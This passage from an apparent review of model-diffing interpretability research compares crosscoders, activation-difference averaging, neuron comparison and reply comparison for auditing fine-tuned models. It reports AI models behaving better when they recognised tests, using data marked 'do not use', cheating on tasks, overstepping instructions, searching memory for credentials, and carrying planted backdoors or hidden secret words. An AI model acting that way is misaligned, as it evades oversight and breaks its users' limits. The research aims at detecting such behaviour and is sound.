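| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Suppressing ten random latents on the honeypots produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase. In a longer test, the model had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally didn't use it, but with the fake-content latent suppressed, it trained on the data and wrote that this broke the policy.

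Some of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on it treating the situation as artificial, so tests may make it look safer than it is in real use. The effect was limited, since even the altered model misbehaved less often than its predecessor. The latents were also only weak predictors of which unaltered runs of an earlier snapshot would misbehave.

Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that further training made this recognition more prominent, so the comparison doesn't seem to have found a new concept. As with the toxic persona latent, a search for latents exclusive to one model could easily have missed this change.

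The result was one of two reasons why test recognition became the main subject of the internal audit, and Anthropic calls for more realistic tests in the card. No latents for deception or secrecy stood out in the comparison, but Anthropic gave this less weight, warning in the card that it doesn't rule out deception.

### A less successful comparison in 2026

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to explain how post-training had changed the model's tendency to misbehave. The researchers took transcripts in which post-trained versions had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had the pretrained and finished models continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the pretrained one, but concealment and destructive actions were slightly less common. The test may exaggerate the increases because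 it used only transcripts in which post-trained models had misbehaved.

The researchers had much less success in tracing these changes to particular latents. A latent's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and they found no clear relation between that effect and how much the latent's activation had shifted. For example, they tested a latent for unsafe and risky code on a transcript in which the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Subtracting the latent reduced the searching because the model used ordinary means for the task instead. Adding a moderate amount also reduced it, because the model began to refuse. A rise in this latent could therefore accompany either more misbehaviour or more caution.

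Searching the training data for phrases from the bad transcripts sometimes worked better. The card suggests that at least some of the changes came from training examples that directly reinforced similar behaviour, and its explanation doesn't rely on a change in any latent.

The summaries of other recent system cards also include evidence from model internals. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 is aware, as it takes some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Both findings concern the finished models, not changes between snapshots.

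### Following concepts through pretraining

A crosscoder can compare more than two versions of a model. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies from throughout pretraining. Each latent had one strength per token and 32 decoder vectors, one for each snapshot, so the norms of those vectors show when a concept appears and fades.

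Some latents were already present in the untrained network. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Latents that respond to the preceding token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents that detect a repeated sequence and help the model continue it formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 latents, more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in when they peaked.

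Most directions turned by almost a right angle around step 1,000 and rotated only gradually afterwards. This slow later rotation makes it more reasonable to use one dictionary for several late snapshots, as was done for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact timing is less certain because the training penalty applies to each snapshot's decoder norm separately and could erase a weak early direction, as in complete shrinkage. As a check, Ge and colleagues compared the decoder norms with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations.

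### Matching the text and the dictionary

Training checkpoints of one model split text into the same tokens, but models from different developers often don't. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B.

If one model tokenizes "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the alignment procedure first compares "1989" with "198" and finds no match. It then extends the shorter side by one token. The texts now match, so it pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9", where the second model has processed the whole number. This worked for 992 of 1,000 sample texts with the first pair of models and 991 with the second. Most failures involved chat transcripts with emoji, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters.

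The procedure skips special tokens. That is a real loss, given how much of Gemma's chat-specific activity was on template tokens.

The dictionary itself is a dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), the design with reserved parts that earlier sections mentioned. It divides the latents into a set $A$ for the first model, a set $B$ for the second and a shared set $S$. Leaving out constant offsets, it rebuilds the activations as

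$$\hat h^A=\sum_{i\in A\cup S}z_i\,d_i^A\qquad\qquad\hat h^B=\sum_{i\in B\cup S}z_i\,d_i^B$$

A latent in $A$ is computed only from the first model's activations and helps reconstruct only those activations. Errors in reconstructing the second model's activations therefore can't push it towards becoming shared. In the main version, each model had about 6,550 latents to itself, or 5% of the 131,072 total. The researchers chose this number in advance, so it doesn't measure how different the models are, and two identical models would get just as many "exclusive" latents.

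In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic test, the DFC found more exclusive concepts but usually produced more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety work, because later tests can rule out false alarms but can't recover differences the DFC missed. This is reasonable as long as those later tests are reliable and take little effort.

The comparison with designated shared latents was less fair because the simulation randomly transformed every shared concept before passing it to the second model. A latent with one direction for both models could hardly have fitted. On real models, the DFC and the standard crosscoder each explained 81.7% of the variance.

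*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one and has the same difficulty. Both models had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their two directions were nearly perpendicular. The paper concludes from this that the crosscoder overestimates sharing, but that doesn't follow, because two models trained separately from scratch have no common coordinates, and even a perfectly shared concept may have unrelated directions in them.

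The final version of that crosscoder forced some latents to have equal directions, which is questionable for the same reason. It found 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the ordinary one and 18,940 shared. The paper leaves interpreting these latents to future research, so the counts are weak evidence that a mixture-of-experts model learns fewer concepts of its own than an ordinary model does.

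### The exclusivity score

To test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a stitching map, which uses a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ to convert one model's activations into the other's as accurately as possible. They used the map to translate a latent's direction, then steered the original model with the original direction and the other model with the translated one, using open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

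Latents that the DFC had reserved for one model received the maximum exclusivity score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents. Scores for shared latents were almost identical in the two designs. This is some evidence that the DFC's exclusive latents are harder to transfer, but a transfer can also fail because of a poor map. For example, one latent made Llama describe floating islands, while its translated version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The latent scored 5, though Qwen very likely has some way to represent floating islands. A random sample of latents that scored 5 included ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years.

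The printed formula for the translated direction, $Wd+b$, may cause some of these failures. Adding $s$ units of $d$ to an activation $h$ changes the output of the map by

$$\big(W(h+sd)+b\big)-\big(Wh+b\big)=sWd$$

so the offset should cancel. If the experiments included it, every translated latent also pushed the target model in one fixed direction. Qwen did produce the same phrase about the user when the researchers steered it with a translated latent for legal language, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

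Jiralerspong and Bricken call a latent exclusive to Qwen if it represents a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They caution that Llama may still represent the concept in another way.

### Politics, copyright and thousands of other latents

The Llama–Qwen comparison left 9,262 exclusive latents that were active and had usable descriptions. Claude flagged 602 of them as potentially relevant to safety or ideology. Most concerned sexual content, violence, hacking and similar subjects, and many had a close equivalent on the other model's list. For example, each model had a supposedly exclusive latent for jailbreaks. Both models refused such requests in similar ways, so these latents were either wrongly classified as exclusive or reflect different internal mechanisms for the same behaviour.

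The most robust finding was a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Its automatic description mentions only human rights, dissent and persecution in China, but steering showed that the latent also affects Qwen's stance. Qwen normally declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but it produced propaganda when the latent was added and a more truthful answer when it was subtracted. Across 30 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, Claude's ratings changed with steering strength for Qwen's answers but barely changed for Llama's.

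In Llama, adding a latent for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Subtracting it had no interpretable effect. When the prompts concerned other countries, steering with the Chinese or American latent still brought China or the United States, respectively, into the reply. Jiralerspong and Bricken take this as evidence that the latents are specific to those two countries. It may also mean that steering forces a topic into the reply rather than changing the model's stance on it.

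Qwen had narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Adding them made Qwen produce pro-government statements without being asked, but subtracting them had no clear effect. Other latents seemed relevant based on the text that activated them, but steering them had no consistent effect. These included Qwen's latents for the Falun Gong movement and the origins of COVID-19, and Llama's latents for Native American history and conservative political rhetoric.

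The second pair of models yielded a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Adding the latent made the model refuse to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the latent was subtracted, the model stopped refusing requests for song lyrics and book passages, but it didn't reproduce the works accurately. Its replies became much less coherent and usually contained invented text.

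This is the best example of an unexpected discovery, because earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political latents but not this difference. A CCP latent also appeared in the DeepSeek model, but that model derives from Qwen, so the replication is only partly independent.

Repeated training of the Llama–Qwen dictionary gave uneven results:

| Latent | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% reserved per model | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5%, three runs |
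|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | missed | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending abroad | missed | missed | found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | missed | missed | missed | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | missed | missed | missed | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | missed | missed | missed | 1 of 3 |

The researchers trained the standard crosscoder only once, so chance may explain some of its misses. It did find a CCP latent, but that latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, far down the list for an auditor who starts at the top. An auditor who trains only one dictionary of either design can't treat a missing latent as evidence that the models agree.

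### Could a comparison have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o?

Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophantic update of April 2025, but they did not test this. OpenAI could probably test it, since it has the model's weights and the dictionary its researchers used to study emergent misalignment.

The closest evidence comes from snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which became less sycophantic during training. On a set of sycophancy prompts, the latent that rose most was for explanatory technical language, and one for factual information came fourth. Anthropic suggests that the model had learned to explain facts instead of reliably agreeing with users. But the latent that rose second most was labeled "helpful, accommodating assistant responses". An auditor who saw that label without knowing how the model behaved might well have concluded that sycophancy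 had increased.

A behavior may also have no single latent that reveals it. To check that the DFC had matched Llama and Qwen properly, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction in Llama that makes it sycophantic. They translated it into Qwen through the ten shared latents most similar to it, and it made Qwen sycophantic too. But none of the dictionary's 131,072 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction. The description of the most similar latent mentioned emotional first-person language and narcissistic personalities, and that of the next mentioned sarcasm, so someone reading them would have little reason to suspect sycophancy.

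A fair test would need the versions of GPT-4o from before and after the April update, along with pairs of versions from updates that didn't cause sycophancy. The analysts shouldn't know which pair is which, because the April update is well known in the field. They would also need a broad mix of text that includes some conversations where flattery could show, such as a user asking for an opinion on a bad business plan. Prompts written only to test sycophancy would reveal what the analysts are supposed to find.

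The analysts should commit to their warnings before seeing how the models behave. A warning should count only if the analysts identify excessive agreement as the problem and steering with the latents behind the warning changes how readily the model agrees. Repeating the training several times would show whether the result depends on luck. The harmless updates would provide a rough false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms on 20 harmless updates, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

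A second team should get the same prompts and amount of time, but see only the models' replies. If that team noticed the flattery just as reliably, the dictionary would not have helped detect it.

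## Comparison methods that need no trained dictionary

Training a crosscoder can take hundreds of millions of tokens, and someone then has to interpret the latents. This effort is justified only if methods that need less compute and labor would miss what the dictionary finds. One such method is to have a language model read both models' replies and list the differences. Others average the change in activations, compare the two models' neurons one by one, or train an adapter that makes the fine-tuned model describe its own changes.

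### The average change in activations

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It runs 10,000 samples of ordinary text through the base and fine-tuned models and takes the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. It then averages over the samples:

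$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is 10,000. The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, and the method doesn't use the fine-tuning data.

Averaging the activation differences between the two models keeps whatever is the same on every text and cancels most of the rest. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.3 of a "baking" direction on every text, along with random changes that have a standard deviation of 2. Over 10,000 texts, the average still contains 0.3 of baking, while the random part shrinks to about $2/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.02$. But a change of strength 5 that appears on one text in 1,000 adds only 0.005 to the average, which is too small to distinguish from the noise.

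ADL translates the average differences into words with the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope inserts an average difference at the end of a prompt that lists words, each followed by an arrow and the same word. The model tends to continue the pattern, so its next prediction suggests a word for the inserted vector. ADL also steers the fine-tuned model with the average difference, at the highest strength that keeps the replies coherent. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering introduced cats into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

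To test whether this information helps an investigator, the team gave it to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent also saw steered and ordinary replies to 20 prompts, and could send a limited number of further prompts to both models. A second model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required little more than the general subject, and a grade of 4 required specific details. The 33 model organisms were made up of 20 with false facts, six trained on bad advice, six that hide a secret word and the one with a preference for cats.

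| Information given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

ADL clearly helped, but the paper's claim that it made the agent over 30 times better at finding details is less solid, because it divides by a baseline success rate of only 1%. That rate presumably counts individual attempts, since 1% of 33 organisms is less than one organism. With five attempts per organism, it would represent one or two successes.

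### Why narrow training leaves such a clear trace

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards baking all the time. To check, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}\qquad\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

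The intervention replaces the fine-tuned activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the base activation's component. If $\bar\delta$ points along the second axis, a fine-tuned activation of (3, 5) and a base activation of (2, 1) give (3, 1). This replacement made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as would be expected if they had overfit to the fine-tuning text. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing the component along almost any direction did some damage.

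The researchers also compared fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained models, so that the difference included the chat-tuning as well as the narrow fine-tuning. The agent identified the planted false facts about as well as before, while chat-tuning alone left little or no readable trace. Narrow fine-tuning therefore leaves a much stronger trace in the average difference than ordinary post-training does, and the researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned model organisms may be poor stand-ins for real models.

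Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the fine-tuning data reduced the trace, and even one sample for every ten fine-tuning documents had a substantial effect. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, so some of the reduction may have occurred because those facts were implanted less strongly.

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by matching how often their model organisms showed the planted quirk. With equal amounts of related and unrelated data, activation oracles did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. Results from the logit lens, which is more similar to ADL, tended to agree with the earlier result. So mixing in unrelated data may weaken the average difference without reliably hiding a quirk from other tools.

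Planting the quirk more realistically had a clearer effect. Szablewski and colleagues built it into the preference data from OLMo 2 1B's original post-training instead of fine-tuning the finished model. With oracles and activation-difference steering, the resulting models had essentially the lowest or second-lowest scores in every quirk family, so an auditor shouldn't expect a 91% success rate on a commercial model.

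### How ADL compares with Delta-Crosscoder

Delta-Crosscoder trains a crosscoder to account for the activation difference as well as both models' activations. It did no better than ADL overall. Kassem and colleagues report that both methods scored perfectly on the secret-word organism and similarly on false facts and bad advice. ADL scored higher on the model that likes cats.

The comparison is approximate. Kassem and colleagues used ADL's best published score for each task, which favours ADL, and did not rerun it. However, their dictionary's training text includes the fine-tuning data by default, so the passages that activate a latent most strongly may come from the same text whose subject the grader has to guess. The two studies also used different grading models.

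Kassem and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method doesn't need an agent to question the model. But ADL's agent reached a grade of 2 for 82% of organisms without asking any questions. Delta-Crosscoder also used about 200 million tokens of training text, while ADL's averages come from 50,000 token positions, or one four-thousandth as many. (Steering and the search for a suitable strength add to ADL's cost.)

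A trained dictionary can separate changes that an average would combine. In the models trained on bad advice, Delta-Crosscoder found one latent that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. Adding the refusal latent made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with jailbreaks. ADL has only one average vector per position, so it would blend the two. An auditor using ADL might correctly guess that the model had learned to give bad financial advice, but not notice that its refusals had changed too.

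### Comparing the models' own neurons

A model already contains something like a dictionary. Each layer's MLP output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_j a_j(h)\,w_j$$

A neuron's activation $a_j$ varies from token to token, but its output vector $w_j$ is fixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore treat each neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same neurons in the same places, so an auditor can compare each neuron with its counterpart without training anything. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, so there is no reconstruction error.

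The change in a neuron's contribution splits into two parts:

$$a_j^{\text{ft}}w_j^{\text{ft}}-a_j^{\text{base}}w_j^{\text{base}}=\left(a_j^{\text{ft}}-a_j^{\text{base}}\right)w_j^{\text{base}}+a_j^{\text{ft}}\left(w_j^{\text{ft}}-w_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

The first part is large if the neuron has the same effect as before but is active on different text, and the second is large if the neuron's effect has changed. This distinction is hard to make with a crosscoder.

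Shone and Dunlap interpret each neuron using the passages that activate it most strongly, an automated description, and a J-lens readout. The J-lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then selects the relevant neurons. Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and preferences learned from unrelated data. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions that formed during pretraining, and that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Steering with neurons worked about as well as with trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

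The finding about reuse agrees with the work on persona latents, where existing directions could make a model misbehave before any bad fine-tuning. It is useful support because it doesn't depend on the choices made in training a dictionary. But the models tested are again narrow model organisms, and helping an auditor find a behaviour is a weaker result than finding it without one.

The researchers also compared base models with public versions that other groups had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, apparently through something like a backdoor. Model comparison is useful here because a model can give the same answers whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden.

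### The dispute over readable neurons

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence and that superposition was the wrong explanation. The essay treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". It estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

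According to Cammarata, many responses that look unrelated grew out of one original meaning. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the technical case for using neurons as interpretable units. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each pass raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Written descriptions of the neurons were 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text.

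The descriptions are less useful to an auditor than that accuracy suggests. A description that says only "cooking" can rule out most random passages, but an auditor may need to distinguish a request for a summary from a request for a critique. The 2.9% figure has a similar weakness. It is an average over all the text, so a rare behaviour could depend on the deleted activations and barely affect it.

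In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) propose looking at a neuron's output as well as the text that activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but the two uses look unrelated from the input text alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

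This makes neurons more useful for steering and for tracing what a model is about to write, but they still aren't equivalent to concepts. For example, a neuron for "John" is little help in finding out whether fine-tuning changed how a model treats religion.

In a reply to Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the sparsity numbers in Tigges and colleagues' paper all come from one model. The reply applies the same 2.9% loss limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measures the share of neurons each must keep on a token. In the Gemma 3 family, this share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow. Goodfire's model needed only 7.8% of the neurons in its selected experts, so that figure doesn't hold for these models. Although the share falls with size, the number of neurons rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model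 needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. Explanations of what a model does on one token could therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron is readable.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply, is about the choice of data. It points out that safety researchers wanted interpretability partly to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including on inputs unlike the training data. A neuron's description may hold up well on ordinary text but fail on the inputs that matter for this purpose. The same objection applies to sparse dictionaries.

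Even if Goodfire is right about individual models, a comparison of two could be hard to interpret. Fine-tuning might slightly change thousands of readable neurons, and an auditor would have to work out what those changes do together. Dictionaries might help by grouping them. The dispute weakens one reason for training a dictionary, but it doesn't show that a list of changed neurons describes the difference better than a dictionary does.

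### Reading the replies

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods that only require prompting both models. They collected both models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group as one proposed difference. The other method passes the replies through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's text. Neither method examines the internals of the models being compared, so the study doesn't test crosscoders or diff-SAEs.

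A judge model checked each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the difference appears, and accuracy is how often it then points to the right model. The two methods performed similarly on both measures, but the simpler one gave more general descriptions:

| Comparison | Main differences found | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a version trained on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, found by both methods | Only the simpler method noticed that average replies had shrunk from 495.8 to 68.1 tokens |
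| Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume that the user is female | Shorter and less detailed replies | Both methods missed the assumption about gender |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and mathematical notation in the newer preview | The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% |

The harmful-advice description was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The method found a serious change in behaviour from a few replies, without anyone choosing prompts about finance. This is a strong result for a method that needs so little compute, although the behaviour was easy to recognise once it appeared.

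Kempf and colleagues later found that in the Gemma failure, the model had never stated its assumption on these prompts, so reading its responses could not have revealed it. They suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have done so, but they did not test this. Their evaluation checks only the differences that a method proposes, so it can't measure how many the method misses, except where they already knew the planted behaviour.

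Replies may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring activations directly. The team has also shifted from its long-term focus on fully breaking models down into interpretable components to work that could help safety within about 18 months. A comparison tool can serve that aim without explaining the whole model.

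### Training a model to describe its changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that starts from the change in the weights. The researchers fine-tune a model in many known ways and use the resulting versions to train an adapter, a small add-on to the weights. With the adapter attached, a new fine-tuned version can describe in words how its training changed it. In two proof-of-concept tests, models accurately described a hidden behaviour or knowledge they had gained from fine-tuning.

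This approach is attractive because it gives the auditor a sentence instead of a list of latents or neurons. However, an adapter trained on known changes might describe an unfamiliar change as the most similar kind it was trained on, and the auditor couldn't detect the mistake from the description alone. The auditor would need to check the description by prompting the model or intervening on its activations.

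### Cost, access and the kinds of change each tool can find

The limits in the table follow partly from the experiments and partly from how the tools work.

| Tool | Access needed | Main cost | Best suited to | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | Ability to prompt both models | Generating and judging replies | Visible changes in content, length or style | Anything the prompts don't bring out |
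| ADL | Activations of two versions of one model | Decoding and steering | A constant lean towards one subject | Broad changes and rare ones |
| Neuron comparison | Weights of two versions of one model | Describing and sorting neurons | Old functions that the model uses differently | Changes in attention or spread thinly over many neurons |
| Trained self-description | Weights of a compatible fine-tuned model | Making labelled examples for training | Changes similar to those examples | Unfamiliar kinds of change |
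| Crosscoder or diff-SAE | Activations of both models | Training and reading the dictionary | Several changes at once, and where each occurs | Weak changes and those absent from the training text |

For a single narrow change, the evidence favours comparing replies and using ADL first, since both need few resources and a dictionary has not clearly outperformed them. The case for a dictionary is stronger for chat-tuning, because ADL found little or no trace of it, while Gemma's crosscoder latents distinguished between kinds of request and reasons for refusing them. An auditor without access to the weights has to rely on replies. A crosscoder is the only one of these internal methods that can compare models with different architectures.

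Most of these tools have difficulty detecting backdoors because they depend on text that may not contain the trigger. The changed weights are present even without the trigger, so weight-based auditing is worth testing on backdoors less conspicuous than those in current model organisms.

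## Can a comparison show that a model's values changed?

Suppose a chat model refused 5 of 100 borderline requests before an update and refuses 20 after it. One of the requests asks how to make a stronger bathroom cleaner by mixing bleach and ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. The extra refusals are a change in behaviour, but they reflect a change in values only if the update altered what the model favours across many situations, for example by making it give more weight to preventing harm relative to being useful.

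### Four reasons to refuse more often

The update may have taught the model that the mixture is toxic. It may have given the model a habit of opening replies with "I'm sorry, but", which makes a refusal the most likely continuation. The model may now play a character, such as a nervous compliance officer. Or its priorities may have changed, so that it gives the same danger more weight than before.

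A toy rule shows how these differ. Let $h$ be how harmful a request seems to the model and $u$ how useful an answer would be. Suppose the model refuses whenever

$$w\,h+c>u$$

where $w$ is the weight it gives to harm and $c$ is a general lean towards refusing. In the old version, $w$ is 1 and $c$ is 0. The cleaner request has $h=2$ and $u=3$, so the old version answers it. New knowledge might raise $h$ to 4, a new priority might raise $w$ to 2, and a new habit might raise $c$ to 1.5. The left side becomes 4, 4 or 3.5, so the model refuses in all three cases. A persona might also double $w$, but only while the model plays the character.

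The refusals look alike, but the four changes should leave different traces and respond differently to interventions:

| What changed | What a comparison should find | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A stronger danger signal while the model reads the request | Patch in the old danger signal. The model answers again, because 2 < 3 |
| Format habit | A change mainly at the start of the reply | Try a trivial, harmless request with $h=0$ and $u=1$. The model refuses even this, because 1.5 > 1 |
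| Persona | Latents for a character, active on unrelated topics too | Subtract the persona direction. The refusals and the tone should both go back to normal |
| Priority | The same danger signal, with a larger effect on the reply | Patch in the old danger signal. The model still refuses, because 2 × 2 > 3, but it answers the trivial request |

Harmfulness and refusal seem to be separable in real models too, though less cleanly. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal further downstream. A refusal rate can't show which of the two changed. The 2026 paper lists among its defects a withdrawn attempt to settle this for its own results by reading the model's activations.

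### From a latent to a value

Suppose a dictionary comparison of the two versions turns up a latent for "declining risky requests". Concluding from it that the model's values changed requires four claims:

1. The latent reflects a real difference between the versions.
2. That difference drives the extra refusals.
3. It has this effect across many situations.
4. It concerns what the model favours, and not what it knows or how it talks.

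Auditors have reasonable tools for showing that a difference is real. BatchTopK avoids most of the known artifacts, Latent Scaling detects many of the rest, and training the dictionary several times shows whether a latent appeared by chance.

Showing that the difference drives behaviour requires an intervention, and it matters whether the intervention adds or subtracts the difference. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary on several models and used its refusal latents to steer a Mistral model. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58%, and the model refused none of 100 harmless requests. Adding a direction can therefore produce refusals in a model that nobody has updated. Showing that an update relied on the direction requires subtracting it from the new version and checking whether refusals fall from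 20 back to about 5.

Wu and Che also tried a subtraction on a behaviour that they had not planted. Qwen 2.5 refused every prompt in a curated political set, and suppressing one internal direction reduced the refusal rate to 64% without affecting 100 prompts on unrelated subjects. Wu and Che warn against taking the result as a judgement about the model's own values, because it depends on the prompts and on which other models they used for comparison.

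Breadth is harder to establish. An auditor who understands what drives a behaviour should be able to predict how it will change in a new situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A second model read a transcript and predicted whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with an SAE's latents than with the transcript alone, and two other tools for reading activations didn't help either.

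The tools' descriptions usually included both the concept that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's descriptions made the link explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The experiment didn't test model diffing, because Karvonen and colleagues studied single models and ruled out steering, which could have revealed the answer. But it suggests that reading a list of latents is a poor way to predict what a model will do elsewhere.

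To tell whether a model is following values or style, an experimenter has to vary the two independently. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of choices in which a user always preferred, for example, avoiding harm in formal language to justice in informal language. Then they swapped the pairing and asked whether the user would prefer avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. On average, nine models chose the option that matched the user's earlier value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

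That benchmark measures what models infer about a user, so the 30% is weak evidence about a model's own values. But the design would suit the refusal case. An auditor could have the updated model choose between a cautious answer in its old style and a risky one in its new style, then repeat the test with the suspicious latent subtracted. If the latent affects only the style, it isn't evidence of a new priority.

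### How post-training shifts expressed values

Two groups have tracked how training changes the opinions that models express. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during post-training. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. *Value Drifts* defines a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities.

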